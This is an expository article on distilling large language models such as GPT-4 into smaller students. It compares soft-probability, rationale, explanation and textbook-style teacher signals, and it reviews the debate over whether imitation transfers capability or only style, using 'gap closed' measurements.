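# Explanation tuning and richer teacher signals in distillation from GPT-4

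## What a teacher model can pass on, and how the gap is measured

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. According to *KDFP* (2026), Bucilua and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006, when they generated synthetic data with a large model and trained a small classifier on it.

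Since 2023, much of the interest in distillation has centred on language models. Developers collected text from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and trained far smaller models on it. Models trained on bare answers picked up the teacher's style better than its ability, so researchers began to ask the teacher for reasons, step-by-step explanations and whole lessons. Researchers still disagree about how much ability this extra text passes on, partly because of how they measure it.

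### Probabilities or text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and one token comes out. Classic distillation uses the probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that much of what a model has learned sits in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. An image classifier may think it very unlikely that a BMW is a garbage truck, yet many times likelier than that it is a carrot. The bare label "BMW" holds none of this. They therefore trained the student to match the teacher's whole distribution, after softening it with a temperature $T$:

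$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's raw score for option $i$. A higher $T$ flattens the distribution, so the small probabilities have some influence on training.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained normally made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the large one's softened probabilities cut its errors to 74. In another run, the researchers removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected one bias term, which they tuned on that same test set. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

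Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the method over to machine translation, and their work is the bridge to present practice. In their word-level version the student matches the teacher's distribution $q$ over the next word at every position $j$ of the target sentence $\mathbf{t}$, given the source sentence $\mathbf{s}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}} = -\sum_{j}\sum_{k} q(t_j = k \mid \mathbf{s}, \mathbf{t}_{<j})\,\log p(t_j = k \mid \mathbf{s}, \mathbf{t}_{<j})$$

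They also wanted the student to match the teacher over whole sentences, but that would require summing over every possible sentence, which is infeasible. Instead, they had the teacher translate the training set and trained the student on the translations as ordinary data. For German and English, each translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Training on these translations still beat word-level matching from English to German and roughly equalled it from Thai to English.

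With GPT-4 the shortcut was the only road open. OpenAI sold access through an API, an interface that returns text, and such interfaces hide the next-token probabilities, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, point out. What remains is supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to predict the tokens of example responses. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write the loss as

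$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|} \log P_S\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

where $q_i$ is a question, $r_i$ is the teacher's response to it, and $P_S$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the question and the response so far. A term is close to zero when the student already expected the token and large when it did not. The sum over the vocabulary, which the word-level loss had, is gone. Each position now supplies one token and no information about the alternatives.

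Developers who hold the teacher's weights can match its probabilities directly, and many have gone back to doing so. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, list the developers of Qwen3, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among them. In this approach, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its full probability distribution at every token. According to *SODA* (2026), fine-tuning on the teacher's text is still the standard baseline for outsiders distilling a proprietary model.

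### One problem, four teacher signals

If a teacher model can pass on only text, developers can still choose what text to request. Chain-of-thought prompting made that choice interesting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave large models a few worked examples with intermediate steps, and the models then wrote out their own steps before answering. With eight examples in the prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM set a new record on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

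They also tried to find out why it worked. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, or wrote the reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no steps. So both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered. But the gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models of that generation wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. Distillation offers a way around this by training the small model on steps that the large one writes.

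In one of their problems, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the solver must work out how many he has now. The table gives invented examples of what a teacher might supply.

| Teacher signal | Text the student trains on | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 11 | 1 |
| Rationale | 2 cans of 3 balls hold 6. 5 + 6 = 11. | 14 |
| Explanation | The question asks for a total, so first find how many balls Roger bought. Each can holds 3 balls, and he bought 2 cans, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 new balls. He already had 5. Adding the new balls to the old ones gives 5 + 6 = 11. Roger now has 11 tennis balls. | 65 |
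| Textbook passage | When objects come in equal groups, multiply the number of groups by the size of each group to find how many there are. If some objects were there already, add them afterwards. Example: a shelf holds 4 books, and Mia adds 3 boxes of 6 books. The boxes hold 3 × 6 = 18 books, so the shelf now holds 4 + 18 = 22. Exercise: a baker has 7 rolls and bakes 5 trays of 8. How many rolls are there now? | 95 |

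(The counts treat each word, number and sign as one token. Real tokenizers differ a little.)

The rationale is a short justification of a single answer. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) used chain-of-thought prompts to elicit rationales, then trained the student on two tasks, predicting the answer and writing the rationale, with a combined loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$. At test time, the student could give the answer without writing a rationale. The explanation is the kind of text Microsoft used to train Orca (2023). Microsoft prompted the teacher to explain its answers with a system message, a standing instruction placed before the question. The textbook passage, which Microsoft used to train its Phi models, teaches the method with other numbers and doesn't mention Roger.

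Reasoning models have since added a longer signal, the reasoning trace, which is the working they write before answering, including false starts and checks. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that a small Qwen3 model in thinking mode wrote traces of hundreds to more than a thousand steps on mathematics problems.

### Why length is a poor guide

In the table, the loss has 65 terms for the explanation and one for the bare answer, but the student doesn't necessarily learn 65 times as much from the explanation. Any competent language model predicts "balls" after "Roger now has 11 tennis", so that term is near zero and the student learns almost nothing from it. Other tokens, such as those in the opening "The question asks", reflect only style, but the loss gives them the same weight as the token "6", on which the answer depends.

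*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) calls a rationale vacuous if it only restates the question with its answer and adds no information. For example, a model asked where to keep mushrooms fresh answers "refrigerator" and justifies this by saying that mushrooms keep fresh in the refrigerator. The REV score measures how much easier it is to predict the answer from the rationale and such a restatement together than from the restatement alone, so a vacuous rationale scores about zero. Two older measures, which assessed only whether a rationale helps to predict the answer, gave vacuous rationales high scores.

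Information also depends on who has to use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's classical theory it holds as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A real reader gets nothing from it. They define usable information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader can actually run:

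$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

This is how much $X$ lowers the reader's best achievable prediction error on $Y$. Computation can raise it, as decryption does. A teacher can similarly raise it for a weak student by spelling out a step it could have skipped, but the student can't use the information in text written far above its level.

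There is some direct evidence for the last point. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, gave students the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and checked whether they could finish it. On the same 1,000 solutions, the average success rate rose from 71.0% for a student with 0.6 billion parameters to 91.9% for one with 4 billion. Ma and colleagues instead held the student fixed and varied the text. They had a language model reword the teacher's traces to make them less useful for training, while keeping the answers correct and the prose coherent. This cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%.

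### An explanation is not the computation

A teacher's explanation is text for a reader. It need not describe how the teacher got its answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) there is a small, clear case. Researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When they asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic's suggested reason is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, and had to learn to do it on its own. (The method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.)

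This is less of a problem for distillation, because an explanation can be useful to the student without being true of the teacher. A student that learned to carry the 1 from Claude's account would have learned a sound way to add, even though Claude did not use it. Good evidence that an explanation is true of the teacher is therefore little evidence that it helps the student, and vice versa.

The experiment with the dots suggests that written steps can also be part of the computation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates two routes from a question to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. The trace may look the same whichever route the model takes. Du and colleagues tested individual steps by restarting the model many times from each point in a trace and counting how often it reached the same final answer. Few steps changed that rate. In one geometry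 problem, a sentence proposing to recheck the setup had no effect, while a very similar one about the coordinates of a point raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Fine-tuning trains the student on both kinds of sentence in the same way. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistent link between faithfulness and correct answers across models and datasets.

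### The gap closed

To compare methods, researchers need a scale. A natural one is the share of the teacher's lead that the student makes up:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{teacher} - \text{base}}$$

The base is the student before it trained on the teacher's output. If the base scores 30, the student 45 and the teacher 70, the student has gained 15 of a possible 40 points and closed 37.5% of the gap. Fu and colleagues use the same formula and call it gap recovery. Burns and colleagues (2023) had already used a ratio of this form in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* for the reverse case, where a weak teacher trains a strong student.

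The share of the gap a student closes depends on which teacher it is compared with. A student that improves from 30 to 45 closes 75% of the gap to a teacher that scores 50, but only 25% of the gap to one that scores 90. Fu and colleagues report that training on a single problem closed 69% of the gap between one student and its teacher, and gave 87% of the gain from training on the full set. Both percentages are correct, but they are easy to confuse.

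The choice of baseline matters as much. Suppose a few worked examples in the prompt lift the untrained base model from 30 to 40. Training then accounts for 5 points of the remaining 30-point gap, or about 17%. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on an 8-billion-parameter teacher's summaries of news articles. The student scored 16.8 points above the base model with forced output formatting, but only 4.9 points above the base model with a few examples in its prompt. On average, it closed 58% of the gap in summary quality, including 92% on writing summaries of the right length but only 12% on keeping them faithful to the article. The test used 93 articles and language models as judges, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the difference between length and faithfulness is large enough to take seriously.

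Even two measures of the same skill can give different results. In a speech-recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the student closed 86% of the gap in classifying short slices of sound but 100% of the gap in word errors.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned several students on answers from GPT-5-Chat, with GPT-4o as the judge. Their scores for ordinary supervised fine-tuning give these figures:

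| Student | Test | Before | After | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | LMSYS | 45.8 | 47.5 | 51.7 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dolly | 45.1 | 44.8 | 49.8 | −6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LMSYS | 44.0 | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Vicuna | 50.0 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 300% |

The training questions came from the same collection as the LMSYS test, so the 3-billion-parameter Qwen unsurprisingly improved there and got worse on Dolly. The ratio in the last row is meaningless. The student started a tenth of a point above its teacher and then got worse, so dividing one negative number by another produced what looks like a large gain. Chaganti warns of this instability and sensibly prints the raw differences beside every ratio.

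### The question in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether richer text from the teacher closes more of the gap than bare answers do, and whether a student that improves this way has learned to reason. Gudibande and colleagues argue that imitation closes "little to none of the gap" on tasks that the training data does not heavily cover, and that effort should go into better base models. Hsieh and colleagues, and later the Orca team, argue that answers alone give the student too little information and that the teacher's reasoning supplies what is missing. The Phi researchers emphasize the quality of the training data, much of which the student sees during pretraining. Li and colleagues, among others, argue that the value of a reasoning trace depends on whether the particular student can follow it. Some researchers suspect that students imitate the style of their teachers' reasoning but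 reach their answers by other means.

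## The case that imitation copies style and leaves capability behind

The sceptical case dates from May 2023. In the previous two months, developers had announced several small models that seemed to match OpenAI's models, or come close, after a few hundred dollars' worth of training on text from OpenAI's models.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca* at Stanford. They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 more. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's newly released LLaMA for three hours. Data and training together cost less than $600. When the five student authors compared the two models' answers blind, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times.

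Later that month, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) introduced a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned for about $300 on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, and reported that it reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The figure came from GPT-4, which scored answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale and gave Vicuna 638 points in total against ChatGPT's 693. The result is less impressive than it looks because LLaMA without any fine-tuning earned 513 points, or 74% of ChatGPT's total. GPT-4 scored two models' answers side by side, and Vicuna's earned 694 points next to LLaMA's but only 638 next to ChatGPT's, so its score depended a good deal on which model it was compared with.

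Both teams acknowledged weaknesses. Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. LMSYS called its own evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that Vicuna was bad at mathematics and reasoning. Even so, many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

### Broad and narrow imitation

Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley had built a model of this kind themselves, called Koala. They then trained a series of students to find out what imitation adds. They used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion, and varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

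Broad imitation aims to copy everything the teacher can do. To attempt this, the researchers assembled ShareGPT-Mix from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The users' requests were varied. The average BLEU score, a measure of overlapping wording, between a request and the one most similar to it was 8%, compared with 61% in an established instruction dataset of similar size.

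Narrow imitation copies the teacher on one task, in this case Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions on topics that Wikipedia covers. The researchers took ten questions with their answers, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for more like them until they had 6,000. A typical question is about the name of the bird in *The Lion King*, with the one-word answer "Zazu".

### What the judges missed

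About 70 crowd workers compared the broad students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, again without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends but leaned slightly more towards ChatGPT. Both the workers and GPT-4 rated larger students higher, but adding more training text soon stopped improving the ratings.

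Broad imitation did not, however, improve on the base model's scores on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), Natural Questions or HumanEval (short programming tasks). On some of these benchmarks, scores fell as the amount of imitation data grew, whereas larger base models scored steadily higher. The conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), added the word problems of GSM8K, with chain-of-thought prompts, and more imitation data did not help there either.

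The students had certainly learned something, though. The researchers measured how closely their answers resembled ChatGPT's in form, and took a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt as the practical ceiling. With that ceiling as the teacher's score, the gap closed looks like this:

| Measure | LLaMA | After broad imitation | ChatGPT | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
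| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Words shared with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Natural Questions, 13B student | 20 | 15 | 31 | −45% |

An example from the paper shows why the answers were hard to judge. The models were asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, both of which train an agent by reward. REINFORCE adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, according to the rewards it collects, which vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which steadies the updates by estimating how good each situation is. ChatGPT gets this mostly right, in an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary. The best student's answer has the same layout and confident tone,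 but its list begins with the claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. It also wrongly treats the actor and the policy as two different things.

A crowd worker with a few minutes per question would probably miss this, though anyone who knows reinforcement learning would spot it at once. The researchers had removed programming questions from the crowd test because workers could not reliably check the answers, and many factual questions have the same problem.

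Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, found a similar weakness in model judges a month later. They trained LaMA on a dozen instruction datasets and had GPT-4 compare the results with text-davinci-003. A model's win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in its answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on text from OpenAI's models won 48.6% of the time, while a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human text won 43.4%. But when 18 researchers and students judged whether each answer was acceptable on its own, the larger model appeared to do better.

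Imitating the teacher's style can make a student's output less toxic. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students wrote less toxic text than the base model because they had learned to decline such requests as ChatGPT does. A student can even produce less toxic text than ChatGPT itself. On a test of hate speech, Wang and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter student trained on ShareGPT produced toxic text 2.5% of the time, against 82.6% for its base model and 27.7% for ChatGPT. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) later isolated the superficial changes that alignment tuning makes to a model. Adding these changes alone to a base model was enough for safety and detoxification but left a gap on school mathematics.

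### Too little text to supply the knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues attribute their results to the amount of data. They argue that ChatGPT learned from a large part of the web, and that fine-tuning on perhaps a thousandth as much text cannot make up the difference. The actual proportion was even smaller, since Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a trillion tokens, about 6,700 times as many as the largest imitation set. On this view, a model gets its knowledge in pretraining, and fine-tuning only teaches it to use that knowledge.

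"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" also warns, citing John Schulman of OpenAI and others, that training a student on answers containing facts it does not have may teach it to guess. The student learns to give confident, specific answers to such questions whether or not it knows the answer. Its list of differences between actor-critic methods and REINFORCE looks very much like the product of such training.

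Narrow imitation worked much better. The conference version added a second narrow task, in which the student trained on ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages and then summarised news articles. ROUGE-1, the score used for these summaries, counts the words they share with a reference summary.

| Student | Training text | Natural Questions | Gap closed | News summaries | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
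| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | | 22.1 | |
| | ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | −50% | 28.7 | 37% |
| | narrow | 22 | 36% | 29.2 | 40% |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | | 27.3 | |
| | ShareGPT-Mix | 15 | −45% | 30.7 | 27% |
| | narrow | 27 | 64% | 33.6 | 50% |
| ChatGPT | | 31 | | 39.9 | |

The researchers conclude that copying one behaviour is far more feasible than copying the whole model. That seems right, but the Natural Questions result does not show that the student learned new facts, because six thousand questions can cover only a small fraction of what the test might ask. More likely, the student learned to give facts it already had in the one or two words that the scoring requires. The same scoring works against the broad students, because a model trained on chat tends to answer at length, and an exact-match test will mark it down even when its answer contains the right fact. Gudibande and colleagues suspect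 that a clash between conversational training and the benchmarks caused the losses. If so, a score of −45% exaggerates how much knowledge the student lost.

The news summaries fit the thesis less well. Only 4% of the ShareGPT requests that the researchers checked by hand asked for a summary, yet broad imitation closed 37% of the gap for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter student, almost as much as training on summaries did. The paper calls the broad students' improvement slight, which understates this result. However, the score is based on shared words, so it probably rewards some aspects of style too.

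### How far the argument reaches

Wang and colleagues tested the thesis almost directly, using the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and a version of the same ShareGPT data. They also trained the model on 100,000 examples with human-written chains of reasoning. The percentages in brackets are the share of the gap to ChatGPT that training closed.

| Test | LLaMA 13B | Trained on ShareGPT | Trained on human reasoning | ChatGPT |
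|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 49.3 (27%) | 44.2 (7%) | 67.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM) | 14.5 | 27.0 (20%) | 40.0 (41%) | 76.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 28.6 | 34.1 (9%) | 23.7 (−8%) | 88.4 |
| Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | – | 70.5 | 6.0 | 83.6 |

Here broad imitation did help, though it closed only a modest share of the gap. Part of the disagreement over MMLU may come from the baseline. Gudibande and colleagues gave the base model five example questions in its prompt, while Wang and colleagues gave it none, which left more room for fine-tuning to raise the score. That can't explain the mathematics result, because there the base model had eight worked examples in its prompt and the student still nearly doubled its score. The two teams simply got different results on this point. Wang and colleagues conclude that imitation can bring large improvements if the data covers a wide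 range of skills. But they agree with Gudibande and colleagues that the base model matters a great deal, and none of their students matched ChatGPT overall.

The column for human reasoning matters more for what came next. These examples averaged 53 tokens, about a seventh of the length of a ShareGPT response, and GPT-4 as judge rated the resulting model poorly. Yet they closed twice as much of the gap in mathematics as the ShareGPT data did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the examples worked because they represented this kind of problem well, which would make the gain a case of narrow training. Even so, the same base model could plainly develop more mathematical ability than it did from chat transcripts.

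Gudibande and colleagues wrote that a far larger and more diverse dataset might succeed where theirs had failed, and they listed their simple data collection methods among the things that could change their conclusions. ShareGPT-Mix contained whatever users had happened to ask. In the sample of 50 requests, 31% wanted a piece of text written and 16% wanted code, and the researchers' categories did not include mathematics. Nobody had systematically asked ChatGPT to show its reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence about imitating chat answers but much weaker evidence about imitating explanations, which Microsoft's Orca team tried soon afterwards.

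The argument from data size is also stronger for facts than for methods. Knowing the capital of Tanzania doesn't help with the capital of Peru, so a student has to see each fact somewhere. A habit such as splitting a problem into steps applies to thousands of problems, and a student might learn it from comparatively few examples.

### Facts and skills in recent tests

Tang and Yang (2026) have since tested this distinction directly in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, using a small artificial world in which they knew exactly what each model had learned. The facts were 25 random tables, each of which turned a pair of digits into another digit. The tables followed no rule, so a model could only memorise them. The skill was combining several lookups. Every student began with 20 of the tables and could do chained calculations, in which each step uses the previous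 result. It could not do branching calculations, in which it must hold one result while working out another. The teachers were copies of the student that had also learned the missing tables, the branching calculations, or both.

The students wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities. On branching calculations of a shape that neither model had trained on, the students reached 79.1%, against 0.7% for students whose teacher had nothing to add. On the missing facts they reached only 13.1%. That looks like strong support for Gudibande and colleagues, but much of the difference came from the loss. Tang and Yang had used the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

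$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_S \,\|\, P_T) = \sum_{v} P_S(v)\,\log\frac{P_S(v)}{P_T(v)}$$

Here $P_S(v)$ and $P_T(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $v$. The student's own probability weights each term, so a correct answer barely counts if the student gives it almost no probability. The forward version swaps the two, which heavily penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. With forward divergence, the students learned substantially more of the facts. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text is a sampled form of the forward version, so the method itself did not stop the Berkeley student models from learning facts, but the text would have had to contain those facts, probably many times over.

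Training on more text does not entirely remove the difficulty. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter student on 60 billion tokens, 400 times the largest Berkeley set, and also gave it the teacher's probabilities. They did this in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The student reasoned better than one trained on the same text without a teacher, but it picked up facts more slowly. The researchers trace this to the teacher's uncertainty. By the end of pretraining, the student could already recall 67% of the facts on which the teacher's predictions were most certain but only 5% of those on which they were least certain, so the facts it still had to learn were mostly those the teacher was least able to teach. When the researchers distilled from the start of pretraining,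 moderate use of the teacher's probabilities improved both reasoning and recall.

For skills, the need for large and diverse data looks doubtful. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained students on long solutions to mathematics problems. Training on 128 attempts at each of 500 problems worked about as well as training on four attempts at each of 16,000. Students trained only on solutions with wrong final answers still made 94.7% of the gain in mathematics that correct solutions brought. Yu and colleagues infer that the student mainly learns to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step work.

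The benefit also spread beyond mathematics. After training on correct solutions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model raised its average score on tests of general knowledge, science and programming from 27.4 to 37.3. Gudibande and colleagues' account would not predict this. Some of the rise is surely better test-taking. The base model scored 16.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option science test on which guessing gives 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

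Plain imitation can still fail much as it did in 2023, even on mathematics. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student fine-tuned on the text of a 30-billion-parameter teacher improved from 15.6% to 17.3% on competition problems. The teacher scored 56.5%, so the student closed 4% of the gap. Training the student on its own attempts, guided by the teacher's probabilities, closed 42%. This student was already a chat model, while most of Yu and colleagues' students were base models, so it may have had less to gain from learning how to lay out a solution.

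Distilled reasoning models can also copy a teacher's style without its capability. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) examined a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On questions that required retrieving knowledge, the student did worse than a comparable reasoning model and in several cases worse than its own base model. In some traces, it wrote "Wait...", as though it had noticed a mistake, and then kept its first guess.

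## The case for training small models on rationales

Gudibande and colleagues got their best results from students that copied a single behaviour, and even those students saw only bare answers or finished summaries. From late 2022, several teams trained narrow students on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers, for practical reasons. Hsieh and colleagues point out that a model with 175 billion parameters needs at least 350 gigabytes of GPU memory to run, which most product teams can't afford. A small model that does one job is far cheaper to run, but training it usually takes thousands of examples with human answers. Hsieh and colleagues proposed replacing some of those examples with rationales.

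### One student, two tasks

In one of their examples, Jesse's room is 11 feet long and 15 feet wide, she already has 16 square feet of carpet, and she wants to know how much more she needs. The answer is (11 × 15) − 16 = 149 square feet. A student model trained only on questions and answers has to infer from many similar problems why it should multiply two of the numbers and subtract the third. The rationale gives it the rule that area is length times width, so the room measures 11 × 15 square feet.

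The researchers collected rationales by giving the 540-billion-parameter PaLM each training question along with about ten worked examples of chain-of-thought reasoning. Where a dataset already had human answers, the student trained on those, and PaLM supplied only the rationales.

The students were T5 models, an older Google family, with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. A prefix told the student which of its two tasks to do: "[label]" called for the answer and "[rationale]" for the rationale. Written out in full, the combined loss is:

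$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f(x_i),\, y_i)}_{\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f(x_i),\, r_i)}_{\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}}$$

Here $f$ is the student, $x_i$ a question, $y_i$ its answer and $r_i$ its rationale. The term $\ell$ is the token-prediction loss of ordinary fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the rationales.

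After training, the student can answer without writing a rationale because the rationale was never an input or output of the answer task. The rationales influence the answers only through the weights, which both tasks share. Learning to write "length × width" after a question about carpet is meant to make the student better at choosing the right operation when it answers. Giving the student the rationale along with the question would have been simpler, but PaLM would then have had to write one for every new question.

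Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) had already used this loss with explanations from GPT-3 in *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*. They took it from earlier work with human explanations, which had not helped T5. They suspect this was because the crowd workers' explanations were often illogical or ungrammatical.

### How much data a rationale saves

Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. In e-SNLI and the harder ANLI, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and SVAMP has arithmetic word problems. The table gives the smallest student's accuracy after training on each full dataset. The last row shows how much of the data the student needed, when trained with PaLM's rationales, to beat answer-only training on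 the full dataset.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Two tasks, rationales from a 20B model | 89.1 | 48.2 | 63.3 | 63.0 |
| Two tasks, rationales from PaLM | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |
| Examples in the full training set | 549,367 | 16,946 | 8,766 | 720 |
| Share needed to beat answers only | 12.5% | 25% | 75% | 80% |

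The best-known result is on e-SNLI, where a student trained with rationales on an eighth of the data beat one trained without them on all of it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because e-SNLI has far more examples than the student needs. With rationales, the other seven-eighths of the dataset added at most 1.1 points, so a slight gain in accuracy can match the effect of hundreds of thousands of extra examples. On SVAMP, rationales saved 144 training problems, and the gain in accuracy amounts to about six of the 200 test problems. ANLI is the strongest case. Rationales raised accuracy there by six points, and a student trained with them needed only a quarter of the data to beat one trained without them on the full set.

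The rationales varied in usefulness. For a CommonsenseQA question about where Sammy might go to be among people, Hsieh and colleagues show a rationale saying that the answer must be a place with many people, and that only "populated areas" has many people. This is close to what REV calls vacuous. It's hard to see what a student model could learn from it, and the gain on CommonsenseQA was only 1.1 points. Rationales from the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX did almost as well on that dataset as PaLM's. On SVAMP, GPT-NeoX's rationales helped little, perhaps because the smaller teacher was worse at arithmetic.

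Rationales should matter most when examples are scarce, and Li and colleagues tested this. With 50 training examples from CommonsenseQA, a 220-million-parameter T5 scored 21.9% after answer-only training, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and 29.3% with explanations. The gain was 2.1 points with 400 examples and 1.5 with the full set. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, the gain was instead larger with 400 examples than with 50. On both datasets, though, the best setting gave explanations more weight when there was less data. For CommonsenseQA, the best $\lambda$ in the loss above was 9 with 50 examples and about 0.7 with 400. Li and colleagues appear to have tuned this weight on the same questions they used to report accuracy, which may account for some of the smaller gains but is unlikely to explain the seven-point gain.

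### What it means to beat the teacher

In Hsieh and colleagues' other well-known result, a student with 770 million parameters beat PaLM, a model 700 times larger, on ANLI after training with rationales on 80% of the dataset. The same student did not match PaLM when trained on answers alone, even with the full dataset. On e-SNLI, even the smallest student beat PaLM, but on CommonsenseQA only the largest did.

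The comparison favored the student. PaLM saw about ten examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The student trained on about 13,600 ANLI questions with human answers, in the same format as the test, so it could pick up the dataset's conventions as well as any skill. On e-SNLI, the smallest student passed PaLM with 0.1% of the training set, or about 550 examples. The likely reason is that ten examples were too few to show PaLM how the dataset distinguishes its three labels, since the student surely didn't learn to reason better than PaLM from 550. A tuned version of PaLM also lost, but the tuning consisted of training a small T5 on PaLM's output.

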